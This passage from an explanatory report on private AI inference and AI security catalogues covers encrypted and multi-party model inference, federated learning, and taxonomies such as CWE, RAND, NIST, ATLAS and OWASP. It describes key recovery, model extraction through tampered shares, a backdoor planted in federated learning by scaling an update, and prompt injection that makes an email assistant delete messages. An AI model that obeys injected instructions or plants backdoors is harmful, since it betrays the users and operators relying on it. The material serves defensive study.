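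Using more GPUs can speed this up further. *Cerium* (2025) reported a Llama 3 8B pass in 43 seconds and a BERT-Base pass in 8.8 seconds on several GPUs. Fan and colleagues describe Themis as the first complete open-source implementation of Llama 3 under this kind of encryption, though *Cerium*'s developers had already released their framework. *TurboFHE* (2026) is meant to make such systems easier to build by automatically dividing calculations among GPUs.

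All of these systems are far slower than unencrypted inference. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB, and an A100 can read roughly 2 terabytes of memory a second, so generating a token without encryption takes about 8 milliseconds at best. Cachemir takes 97 seconds, about 12,000 times as long. At that rate, an answer of 270 tokens, or around 200 words, would take more than seven hours instead of a few seconds. By a similar estimate, Themis is tens of thousands of times slower than unencrypted inference.

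Chips built specifically for homomorphic encryption would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. On small models, *Cerium* came within a factor of 4.4 of the best designs for such chips. For now, homomorphic encryption suits small models and tasks where an answer can wait, such as an overnight check of a few medical images. Trusted hardware is faster for a chatbot.

### Fine-tuning on encrypted data

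A hospital may want to adapt a model to its patient letters without showing the letters to the company that runs the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on encrypted data in *FELID*. In their method, the hospital encrypts the letters, and the server calculates the model's errors and the changes to its weights without decrypting anything. The changes stay encrypted too, so the server can use the adapted model but can't read what the model learned.

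Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation this task requires in three ways. They use a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and, for each large weight matrix, trains only two thin matrices whose product adjusts it. They replace softmax with a function of the distance between tokens, which needs no division. They also calculate functions such as GELU during bootstrapping, so the server refreshes a ciphertext and applies the function in one step.

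Their model has two layers, compared with 12 in BERT-Base. On one H200 GPU, training on a batch of 16 examples took 650.6 seconds, eight times faster than the previous best method on the same hardware. The detailed results show that this is the time for a single batch, although the paper's abstract presents it as the time for the whole fine-tuning. Training on 2,000 letters five times would take 625 batches, or nearly five days.

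Encryption's effect on quality depended on which function replaced softmax. With a Gaussian function, the average score on three language tasks was 0.750 without encryption and 0.746 with it. With a simpler function, encryption lowered the average from 0.755 to 0.736, mostly because of one task. Zhang and colleagues call the impact minimal, which fits the Gaussian result better than the other.

### Who is protected from whom

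These systems protect the user's data from the server. The prompt, the intermediate results and the answer stay encrypted, and only the user has the key. They do not hide who sent a request or how long the text is.

The original weights are usually not encrypted, so an intruder on the company's server can copy them as easily as before. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret from the user, who never receives them but can still try to copy the model's behaviour by querying it. In Themis and *FELID*, the client also has the embedding table, which is part of the model.

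Encrypting the weights as well would hide them from a rented data centre. Every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers, which is slower, and somebody would have to hold the key. The agency could use it to decrypt the company's weights, and the company could use it to decrypt the selfies. Protocols that divide the secrets between the parties can avoid this choice.

Hiding the prompts also makes it harder for a provider to stop misuse. A server can't screen encrypted text for dangerous requests or hidden instructions, and it can't detect thousands of near-identical prompts from a company trying to copy the model. It can still limit the number of requests, and encrypted computation is slow, which also makes copying a model harder.

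### How a shared result can reveal the key

A CKKS decryption contains the message plus a small error, as Garimella and colleagues note, and that error can give away the key. In the toy scheme, the pair (123, 64) decrypts to 203, or 2.03 after dividing by the scale. Suppose the agency shares the figure 2.03 with the company, perhaps because it is querying a result. The company has the ciphertext, so it knows that

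64 − 123 × key = 203 (mod 1,000)

The company rearranges this to 123 × key = 861, so the key is 7. The noise had been hiding the key, but the agency revealed the exact noise by sharing an unrounded result. The company can now decrypt every selfie the agency has encrypted with that key.

The same attack can work against the full scheme. The key is a polynomial with 65,536 unknown coefficients, and one complete decryption at full precision gives that many equations. A user who keeps the decrypted results private is safe from this attack, but sharing them with anyone who also has the ciphertexts, such as the server, could expose the key.

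In the toy scheme, the agency could round the result to 2 before sharing it. CKKS messages are decimals, so they have no natural rounding point, and even after rounding, a value close to a rounding boundary can still reveal something about the error. The usual fix is to hide the original error by adding enough fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. The added noise reduces precision, so the scheme has to carry more digits from the start.

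### No proof that the server ran the right model

Homomorphic encryption has to let the server change ciphertexts, so it can't detect tampering the way AES-GCM does. Anyone who intercepts (123, 64) can turn an encrypted 2 into an encrypted 4 by doubling both numbers, without knowing the key.

A dishonest server could also charge for Llama 3 8B but run a model an eighth of the size, or ignore the selfie and return an encrypted score of 0.95 for every applicant. The agency would decrypt the result and see no sign that anything was wrong.

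The designers of these systems mostly exclude this case by assuming an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Li and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that cheating would make the inference fail and so benefit nobody. That doesn't hold for a provider that saves money by running a smaller model, whose answers may look reasonable.

If the model is public, the user can run some test inputs on an unencrypted copy, send the same inputs to the server in encrypted form and compare the answers. The server can't tell which requests are tests. Such tests would quickly expose a server that always uses the wrong model. The user would need about 300 of them to be fairly sure of catching a server that cheats on 1 per cent of requests. At Cachemir's speed, that would take eight hours even if each test generated only one token.

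## Splitting a computation so that no party sees the data

With homomorphic encryption, whoever holds the key can read everything encrypted with it. Secure multi-party computation is a protocol that needs no such key and lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The benefits agency could split each selfie between two servers run by different companies, and neither company could see the face unless they combined their shares.

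### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

To share the number 6, the agency picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 735, and gives it to server A. It gives 271 to server B. The two shares add up to 1,006, which wraps round to 6 as in the toy encryption scheme. Server A can't learn anything about the secret from 735, because every possible secret matches exactly one possible share at server B. Unlike the security of homomorphic encryption, this secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

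Suppose the agency also shares the number 4 as 120 and 884. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 855, and server B gets 1,155, which wraps round to 155. Adding 855 and 155 gives 1,010, which wraps round to 10. The servers can also multiply a secret by a known weight without exchanging messages, because each one multiplies its own share by that weight.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because each server would need the other's shares. The standard solution, which Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance, made up of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. Each server holds a share of each number. In this example, the secrets are *x* = 6 and *y* = 4, and the triple is (2, 5, 10).

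| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 735 | 271 | 6 |
| *y* | 120 | 884 | 4 |
| *a* | 640 | 362 | 2 |
| *b* | 17 | 988 | 5 |
| *c* | 450 | 560 | 10 |

Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. They then exchange the results, which reveals *x* − *a* = 4 and *y* − *b* = −1. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, give the formula for the product:

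*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

= 10 + 4 × 5 + (−1) × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 24

The servers never see 24 either, because each computes only a share of it. Server A computes 450 + 4 × 17 − 640 − 4 = −126, which wraps round to 874. Server B computes 560 + 4 × 988 − 362 = 4,150, which wraps round to 150.

Revealing the 4 is safe because *a* was random, so any value of *x* could have produced it. But the servers can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same *a*, subtracting one revealed number from the other would give the difference between the secrets.

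The servers can get triples from a third party, called a dealer, or generate them jointly using slower cryptography. The dealer must be separate from both servers, because anyone who knows that *a* is 2 and sees that *x* − *a* is 4 can work out that *x* is 6.

### Running a transformer this way

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between large matrix products and functions such as softmax. In Pang, Zhu and colleagues, in *BOLT*, the client and the company's server handle these two kinds of step differently:

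1. The client encrypts its input, and the server multiplies it by the weights using homomorphic encryption.
2. The server adds a random number *r* to each encrypted result *v* and sends it back. The client decrypts *v* + *r*, and the server keeps −*r*, so they now hold shares of *v*.
3. Together they compute the softmax, or another awkward function, on the shares.
4. The client encrypts its new shares and sends them to the server, which adds its own. The server now has an encrypted input for the next matrix product.

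The fresh encryption in step 4 removes the need for slow bootstrapping. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with encryption alone, using the same encryption software on BERT-base, the small text classifier. On a fast local network, their mixed system ran 3.5 times as fast as one encryption-only system and 1.9 times as fast as another.

Step 3 takes many multiplications and comparisons. For example, *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates the GELU function in four pieces, using 0 for inputs below −4, two polynomials between −4 and 3, and the input itself above 3. The parties must calculate every piece and then use hidden switches to select the right one, because revealing which piece applied would show roughly how large the input was.

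### Why waiting takes so long

A round is an exchange of messages that the parties must finish before they can continue. One message can carry masked numbers for all 393,216 inputs to a GELU step in BERT-base, but a multiplication that depends on an earlier result needs another round. In BOLT, the softmax in each layer takes 229 rounds, while some of the large matrix products take only two.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, estimate the total time as

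*T* = computing time + 2*B* ÷ bandwidth + *R* × round-trip delay

where *B* is the data each party sends and *R* is the number of rounds. BOLT needs 10,901 rounds for BERT-base. Raising the round-trip delay from 40 to 80 milliseconds should therefore add 10,901 × 0.04 = 436 seconds. Pang and colleagues measured an increase of 506 seconds, from 913 to 1,419, at 200 megabits per second. At the longer delay, waiting for messages accounts for about 870 seconds, more than half the total, and a faster processor wouldn't shorten it.

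On a very fast connection, computing takes longer than communicating. Ma and colleagues' system computes for 1.02 seconds and communicates for 0.13 seconds when it runs BERT-base on their test machines. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured small models with no network delay, and increasing the number of parties from two to five still raised the time from under a second to several seconds.

### From PUMA to current systems

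According to its developers, PUMA was the first system to use secure multi-party computation to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. It splits every number into three shares and gives each of three servers a different pair. The servers can then multiply without triples, but any two servers could combine their shares to recover the original numbers.

BOLT uses only a client and a server. BERT-base needed 25.7 GB of traffic with BOLT, compared with 281 GB with an earlier system called Iron, partly because BOLT discarded the half of the input tokens that seemed least important. BumbleBee then reduced the traffic further without discarding tokens.

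EncFormer, from April 2026, packs two numbers into each encrypted slot when it converts data between encrypted form and shares, where earlier systems packed one. The table compares it with the earlier systems and with FuseFSS. The BumbleBee figures are the ones Zhu and colleagues cite.

| System | Parties | Model and input | Network | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | three servers | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | local, 0.1 ms delay | 1.8 GB | 200 s for one new token |
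| BOLT | client and server | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 25.7 GB | 29 min |
| BumbleBee | client and server | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 5.8 GB | 21.3 min |
| EncFormer | client and server | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 2.2 GB | 8.9 min |
| EncFormer | client and server | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms | 2.2 GB | 2.1 min |
| FuseFSS | two servers | BERT-base, 128 tokens | very fast link | 0.89 GB | 1.15 s |
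| FuseFSS | two servers | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | very fast link | not given | 10.6 s |

Zhu and colleagues measured EncFormer's computing time but calculated its network time from the number of bytes and rounds. Their traffic figure also leaves out the conversions, which add about 10 per cent. Their claim that EncFormer is 9.8 times as fast as BOLT on average looks too generous. For the slower network in the table, they list BOLT at 123 minutes, whereas Pang and colleagues measured 52 minutes even when BOLT kept every token. Even on the fast network, EncFormer is roughly 30,000 times slower than running BERT-base unprotected on the same GPU.

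FuseFSS is much faster because it does more of the work in advance and protects less. For a function such as GELU, the servers reveal only a masked input. Each server then uses a prepared key to look up its shares of the right polynomial's coefficients, without sending more messages. This technique is called function secret sharing. The model is normally public, so both servers can read the weights.

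Each prepared key works only once. One pass of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 tokens uses 160 GB of keys. Delivering them at a gigabyte per second would take 160 seconds, 15 times as long as the pass itself. The published times also assume that the two servers are close together. For BERT-base on a slower network with a 4-millisecond delay, Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds instead of 1.15. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of communication, so network delay and sending data would each account for about 4.5 seconds.

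With that overhead included, FuseFSS still compares well with Themis, which uses only homomorphic encryption and took 366 seconds for 128 tokens on a similar model. But Themis users don't have to trust two companies not to collude. Fan and colleagues, who built Themis, list that assumption and heavy network traffic as drawbacks of multi-party systems.

Long documents remain slow to process because attention compares every token with every other. Going from 128 to 2,048 tokens multiplies the number of pairs by 256. The EncFormer team (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in *FESC* by using Mamba-2, which processes the text in order and updates a running summary, so the work grows in proportion to the length. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU. An organisation that already depends on a particular transformer would have to replace its model to use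 this design.

### If the parties collude or cheat

If the two servers pool their shares, they can read every selfie. They could do this later from stored copies, and the agency could not detect it. Two departments of one company, or two companies that have to obey the same court order, are therefore a poor choice to run the servers. In the client-and-server systems, the client holds one set of shares, so nobody can recover the client's input without its help. But the client has to stay online and send gigabytes of data for each query.

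Most of these systems also assume that both parties follow the protocol. Pang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the client already has to trust the server to provide the service, and that protection against cheating would make the system slower. The first reason doesn't apply to a client who wants to steal the model.

Such a client can change its own shares. Suppose it runs the same query twice, and the second time it adds 1 to its share of one number entering the last layer. The hidden number rises by 1, so the final score changes by the weight that multiplies it. BERT-base has 768 numbers at that point, so 769 runs would reveal all the weights behind one score. The client may also be able to work back to earlier layers. GELU returns almost exactly its input when the input is above 3, so adding a large number to a neuron's input makes that neuron behave like part of a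 linear model, which is easy to copy. The protocol that protects the client's data makes these attacks possible, because without it the client would control only what enters the first layer.

One way to stop this is to attach a hidden tag to every number. The parties hold shares of *x* and of *kx*, where *k* is a secret that neither of them knows. A client who adds 1 to *x* would also have to add *k* to the tag, and the parties detect a wrong guess when they check the tags. In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe a three-party system that stays secure against parties who break the protocol. They claim that it runs at least as fast as BOLT and BumbleBee, but that comparison leaves out the preparation done before the query arrives.

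### Training without collecting the data

With federated learning, several hospitals can train one model on their patients' records without sending those records to a central server. The server sends the model's current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns only the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more records, and repeats the process.

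The updates can reveal the records. Take a layer that multiplies inputs *xⱼ* by weights *wᵢⱼ* and adds a constant *bᵢ* to get each output *zᵢ*. For a single record, the slopes of the error *L* are

∂*L*/∂*wᵢⱼ* = *gᵢxⱼ* and ∂*L*/∂*bᵢ* = *gᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the slope with respect to *zᵢ*. Dividing the first by the second gives *xⱼ*. If a hospital sends slopes of 0.10 and 0.18 for two weights and 0.20 for the constant, the server knows that the inputs were 0.5 and 0.9. If this is the model's first layer, those inputs are the patient's record.

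An update based on many records mixes their slopes together, so this division no longer gives any one record exactly. The server can instead start with made-up records, calculate the update they would produce and adjust the records until their update matches the real one. This gets harder as a hospital uses more records or takes more training steps before replying. A dishonest server can make the records easier to recover by sending weights that make a neuron respond to only one record in the batch.

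Text can leak even without a search. In many language models, each token has its own row in a table of numbers, and training changes only the rows for tokens that appeared in the training text. A hospital's update would then show which words were in its patients' letters.

### Showing the server only the total

Secure aggregation hides each update but lets the server calculate the sum. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 3 and 4 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a random number: 20 for hospitals A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the number and the other subtracts it:

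- A sends 5 + 20 + 7 = 32
- B sends 3 − 20 + 11 = −6
- C sends 4 − 7 − 11 = −14

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets 32 − 6 − 14 = 12, the sum of the three updates. Real systems also make the numbers wrap round, as in secret sharing, so that the size of a message reveals nothing.

If hospital C loses its connection before sending, the other two messages add up to 26 instead of 8. To prepare for this, each hospital first splits the information needed to recreate its random numbers among the others. If enough of them cooperate, they can help the server remove the leftover 18. The hospitals need a further layer of masking in case the server falsely claims that C dropped out and uses their help to unmask C's message.

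Secure aggregation uses few resources compared with running a transformer on shares. The hospitals can generate millions of random numbers from one short shared seed, so a masked update is about the same size as an ordinary one. Agreeing on the seeds takes more work as the group grows, since each pair needs a seed and 1,000 participants form 499,500 pairs.

A total can still reveal a lot about a small group. If only two hospitals take part, either one can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The hospitals can limit what the total reveals with differential privacy.

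### When nobody can inspect the inputs

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the updates, so it can't tell who contributed what. Suppose 100 organisations train a face matcher together, and one of them wants to plant the yellow-sticker backdoor. It trains a backdoored version and multiplies its update by 100 before sending it. Averaging divides the update by 100, so the backdoor enters the shared model at full strength. The server could notice that the total looked strange, but it would need to see the separate updates to identify the organisation whose update was about a hundred times larger than the rest.

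Private queries create a similar problem, as they do under homomorphic encryption. Ma and colleagues suggest checking users' identities, limiting how often they can ask, and auditing answers where the system reveals them. Auditing doesn't work in a system such as EncFormer, where only the client sees the answer.

Cryptographers usually check hidden data with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the data satisfies a rule without revealing it. A server could require each organisation to prove that its update's length is at most some limit *B*. In a simple average of 100 updates, one attacker could then move the result by at most *B*/100 in each round.

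Even this simple rule takes a lot of work to check. Suppose each organisation splits its update between two servers, which square every number and compare the total with *B*². An attacker could pass this check by sending a large number whose square wraps round. With a modulus of 1,000, the square of 500 is 250,000, which becomes 0. The servers must therefore also check that every number is small, for example by having the organisation share each one as 16 bits and checking that each bit is 0 or 1.

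That makes about 17 multiplications per weight. If each server sends 8 bytes per multiplication, a model with a million weights needs 136 MB of traffic in each direction for every organisation in every round, and a model with 8 billion weights would need about 1.1 terabytes. In better protocols, the organisation does the multiplications itself and sends a compact proof that it did them correctly. This reduces the traffic between the servers but requires more computing from each participant.

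The proof also shows only that the update is short, so an attacker can keep every update within the limit and still build up a backdoor over many rounds. Nobody has a formula for checking that an update contains no backdoor, or that a request is not asking for help with a weapon.

Two servers could screen hidden prompts by running a classifier on the shares and revealing only whether it flagged the prompt. Judging by FuseFSS's figures, a classifier the size of BERT-base would take about 1.15 seconds and use 13.7 GB of single-use keys for each 128-token prompt. The provider would then have to decide whether to block a customer without being able to read the prompt to check for a false alarm.

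## Catalogues of weaknesses and attacks

Encryption does not fix most flaws in the model itself, so the owner still has to look for them. The owner can start with a catalogue of known types of flaw.

Each type of weakness or attack in a catalogue has a name, a number and a description. An engineer at the benefits agency might call a model file that runs code an "unsafe load", while a scanner's report lists it as "pickle code execution". If both also include the number CWE-502, readers can tell that the two terms refer to the same weakness. The agency can also ask whether a scanner detects CWE-502 before buying the scanner.

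The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) grew out of an earlier scheme that sorted more than 1,500 publicly recorded vulnerabilities into about 290 types, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*. MITRE published the first draft of CWE in March 2006 so that developers could see which mistakes lay behind many vulnerabilities and stop making them.

That only works if people record the cause of a flaw. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the project at MITRE, explains that newcomers often confuse a vulnerability with the weakness behind it and classify flaws by their effects. The flaw in Ollama, for example, leaked passwords from a server's memory because Ollama used the size written in a file without checking it. Developers can search their own programs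 for that mistake, but they would learn very little from an entry filed under "leaks".

### What one entry describes

The main AI catalogues overlap a lot, but their entries describe different things. The email assistant discussed earlier, which deletes a user's messages because of instructions hidden in a PDF, illustrates the difference.

- An entry in CWE describes a weakness, which here is the way the assistant mixes the PDF with its own instructions.
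- An entry in NIST's 2025 guide, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes an attack, which is the planting of instructions in a document.
- An entry in MITRE ATLAS describes an attacker's technique, one step in a longer operation.
- An entry in an OWASP Top 10 list describes a risk and ranks it against others.

RAND's July 2026 framework sorts flaws by the part of the system where they arise. RAND calls these types of flaw "classes of vulnerability", although in CWE's terms they are weaknesses.

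### Four weaknesses specific to AI

Version 4.20 of CWE, released on 30 April 2026, contained 944 weaknesses. It introduced view 1448, a selection of 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists only four of them.

| Number | What is wrong with the product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | it doesn't properly detect or handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system | a face matcher accepts an impostor's altered selfie |
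| CWE-1426 | it doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | a toolkit runs a model's answer as code |
| CWE-1427 | it builds prompts in a way that stops the model telling outside input from the developer's instructions | an assistant obeys a PDF |
| CWE-1434 | it runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | a medical chatbot picks its words too randomly |

CWE-1434 is the easiest of the four to fix. Many language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. If *zᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, then

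probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the right token scores 4 and the only alternative, a wrong one, scores 2. The model picks the wrong token 12 per cent of the time at *T* = 1 and 27 per cent of the time at *T* = 2. An owner can repair this by lowering *T*. But MITRE's definition applies only if the error rate is "unacceptably high", so the owner first has to decide what rate is acceptable.

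The leading model on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, so probably every image classifier in use has the weakness listed as CWE-1039 to some degree. A supplier who admits to CWE-1039 has therefore told the agency almost nothing, and the agency still needs the classifier's measured accuracy under attack and the conditions of the test.

MITRE has added AI weaknesses slowly. MITRE (2024) announced one in November, and the CWE Program announced CWE-1434 in September 2025. MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes an AI working group whose job is to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI weaknesses.

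### Thirteen ordinary ones

The other 13 weaknesses in the view also occur in non-AI software. The table groups them by what goes wrong and gives an example of how each group could affect an AI product.

| What goes wrong | CWE numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product treats input as a command, code or a template | 77, 78, 94, 95, 1336 | a model file contains a chat template that runs code on the server |
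| Output breaks the program or web page that receives it | 79, 116 | a chatbot's answer contains a script, which the user's browser runs |
| The product handles files unsafely | 22, 434, 502 | a server accepts a malicious pickle file |
| A user or program can do more than it should | 250, 862 | an assistant that only needs to read email can also delete it |
| The server fetches an address chosen by an attacker | 918 | a chatbot "summarises" a page on the company's private network |

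MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* has 16 entries, three of which (CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434) also appear in the AI-specific list. The two lists therefore contain 17 distinct entries, although their totals add up to 20. The overlap looks odd, since a product with no language model can't build prompts for one.

The view also isn't a complete checklist. The Ollama flaw was an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), which is not among the 17 entries. More seriously, none of the 17 is specifically about poisoned training data, backdoors, membership inference or model extraction, so a company could check its face matcher against every entry and still miss the yellow-sticker attack.

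Anyone recording a flaw should use the number of the weakness itself. MITRE prohibits using 1446, 1447 or 1448 for this purpose because they identify only groups of entries. Labelling a flaw "CWE-1446" would tell readers little more than that it involves AI.

MITRE classifies weaknesses at several levels of detail. CWE-1039 is a class, which is very abstract. The other three AI-specific entries are bases, which should be detailed enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the problem. CWE-95 is a variant, which is narrower than a base, and covers input that a program runs through a function such as `eval`. Summers told Help Net Security that people increasingly choose bases and variants when they record flaws, which makes the records more useful to developers.

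### Where the attack hides the weakness

In its notes on the view, MITRE acknowledges that common AI attacks are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. Most research has focused on the attacks.

Poisoning is hard to catalogue as a weakness because the word names an attack. The weakness behind it could be that the developer accepts training data from strangers without checking it, or that training lets a few hundred examples create a backdoor. The developer can improve the checks, but nobody knows a reliable way to stop a model from learning what is in its data. If an entry covered only the unchecked data, developers would have something to fix, but some would then assume they had no backdoors. An entry covering only the way models learn would apply to nearly all of them and suggest no fix.

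MITRE also questions how important the difference between control and data is, though AI researchers often blame prompt injection on models' failure to separate the two. CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, which can come from the design, the code, the settings or the training data, so an assistant that deletes email on a stranger's orders has a weakness whatever the cause. This approach is sensible for a catalogue because MITRE can describe a flaw before anyone fully understands it. It helps less with repairs, since bad settings and bad training data need very different fixes.

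CIRCL's copy of the prompt injection entry, *CWE 1427*, places it under CWE-77, command injection, and gives its full name as "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". For an ordinary command, neutralising input means removing or escaping special characters, but natural language has no fixed set of them. According to the entry, the model often cannot distinguish the malicious parts of a prompt from the rest. A developer who took the name literally might spend months filtering words, although limiting what the assistant can do would protect users better.

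### What changed in CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). It adds 16 weaknesses, including CWE-1461, which covers hardware designs that behave differently once built than in simulation. View 1448 is still the only view for AI products in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. MITRE also publishes a report of every change since version 4.20, so a company that has already checked its system against the view can see what to recheck.

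The most useful change for AI is a new way to record when a weakness arises. Older entries used the stages of ordinary software development, such as "Architecture and Design" or "Implementation", which fit a face matcher badly. If someone poisons the training photographs, the weakness arises while the developer is collecting data, perhaps before anyone has written the training code.

CWE 5.0 allows separate lists of phases for AI and for hardware. MITRE can attach an AI phase to the parts of an entry that describe how the weakness gets into a product, how to detect it and how to reduce it. In test data released before version 5.0, MITRE (2026) included an invented weakness that entered the product during both "Architecture and Design" and an AI phase called "Prompting". MITRE warned in the test data that the phases might change before release.

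A weakness could now have one phase for its cause and another for its detection. For instance, a backdoor could enter while the developer collects data but be found only when someone examines the finished model's weights. Cisco argues that fixing an AI weakness early saves the cost of the vulnerabilities it would cause later. The phases could help a company divide up that work, but only once MITRE has written entries for the flaws that arise in training.

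MITRE can also now label the alternative names that entries often give by type, which bears on the confusion between attacks and weaknesses. The test data included the label "Attack-Focused", which would suit the name "prompt injection" in CWE-1427.

Some software that reads CWE automatically will need updating, for example because MITRE has renamed CWE's "categories" to "groupings", as people confused them with classes. MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day, with the new content in the old format, so a security tool that still shows a 4.x version is not necessarily out of date.

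### RAND's 31 classes

CWE's developers looked for patterns in recorded flaws. Alhajjar and colleagues instead derived their 31 classes by dividing a generative AI system into components and asking where and how flaws could arise in each. The components ranged from the training data and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) through the model's layers to the user interface.

Starting the analysis from the components can reveal a flaw before anyone has exploited it, but not how often the flaw occurs in practice. A collection of recorded vulnerabilities is useful for measuring that frequency.

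This difference explains why MITRE and RAND appear to contradict each other. According to MITRE's notes, many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to common weaknesses found in most kinds of software, while RAND found that most of its classes differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. MITRE is describing reports, whereas RAND is counting types. If a hundred reports described unsafe file loading and one described a new kind of backdoor, most reports would be ordinary even though half the types were new.

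Alhajjar and colleagues judged that flaws in the training data pose the greatest overall risk. They reasoned that poisoned or unverified data can plant a weakness during development, which spreads to every product built on the model and can affect the model's behaviour for a long time. The experiments on backdoors support this. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a planted command survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged.

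They also found major exposure where outside text enters the system. This includes the context window, which is all the text the model can process at once, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant ones to the prompt. Attacks here take far less preparation than attacks on training, and an attacker can email instructions to an assistant and find out the next day whether it followed them.

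A high rating for training data therefore doesn't mean that every owner should start there. A company that trains its own model controls the data and can record where it came from, as RAND recommends. The benefits agency, which buys a finished model, usually can't inspect the training data. Its best options are to ask the supplier for those records, watch how the model behaves, and limit what the rest of the system does with the model's answers. Smith and Ingram's point about ordinary hacking still applies, because a framework built around a model's components gives little guidance on stolen passwords.

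RAND wants owners to treat some of the partly patchable classes as permanent risks. After an update, owners need to keep the case open and record how often the attack still succeeds, what limits the damage and when to test again.

RAND also calls for clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities and fitting them into the existing systems. Much work remains, since CWE's view for AI has no entry devoted to training data, which RAND rates as the greatest risk.

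### Attacks, techniques and ranked risks

NIST's guide covers training data in detail. Its 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as face matchers, separately from generative ones. For predictive systems, it divides attacks into evasion (fooling a finished model), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. It also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, so a tester can use it to plan an experiment. The guide discusses defences too, but a developer looking for the mistake to fix in a particular product will find CWE easier to use.

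MITRE ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking techniques. It groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. *Poison AI Model* is a typical entry. The last three digits of its number, AML.T0018.000, mark it as a narrower form of technique AML.T0018.

That entry covers attackers who change a model's weights directly, train it on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or interfere with training in some other way. These all achieve the same thing for the attacker, but each needs a different defence. A signature on the model file, for example, helps only against changes made after release. D3FEND, another MITRE catalogue, connects attacks to defences through the files, programs and other objects that both involve. It lists no such objects for this technique yet, so a defender can't use it to look up a countermeasure.

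OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes several lists. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks these risks:

1. prompt injection
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. the supply chain
4. poisoning of data and models
5. improper handling of output
6. excessive agency, meaning that the model can do too much
7. leakage of the system prompt, the developer's own instructions
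8. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which retrieval systems use to find documents
9. misinformation
10. unbounded consumption of computing power

The list is short enough for a manager to read, so it probably reaches more people than the other catalogues. But it mixes different kinds of entry: prompt injection is an attack, improper handling of output is a weakness, and misinformation is a result. A single incident can therefore fall under three of the ten. The ranking is also general, and a company whose chatbot has no tools can rank excessive agency much lower than sixth.

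The agency's face matcher isn't a language model, so OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 suits it better. The list, a 2023 draft, includes altered inputs, poisoning, membership inference and model theft. OWASP's AI Exchange is more detailed and groups some threats by when they occur. Its *Development-time threats*, for instance, covers leaks and poisoning that happen while engineers are building a system, including those that come through their suppliers.

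CWE 5.0 has a view that matches weaknesses to the risks in OWASP's Top Ten for web applications. It has none for OWASP's AI lists, so a company that uses CWE with those lists has to match the entries itself. Some matches are easy, such as "Excessive Agency", which MITRE gives as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges.

### One flaw in five catalogues

All five catalogues cover prompt injection, but each leads a tester to look at something different.

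| Catalogue | Where prompt injection appears | What a tester would check |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, a type of command injection | how the application builds its prompts |
| RAND's framework | flaws in the context window, retrieval and the boundaries of the prompt | every point where outside text enters |
| NIST's guide | direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, as separate attacks | whether an attacker can reach a given goal by either route |
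| MITRE ATLAS | the technique LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051 | what the attacker could do before and after it |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | first of ten risks | whether the owner has dealt with the risk at all |

The catalogues agree that the danger can come from text in documents and web pages as well as from what a user types. A company that carefully follows one catalogue could still leave a gap.

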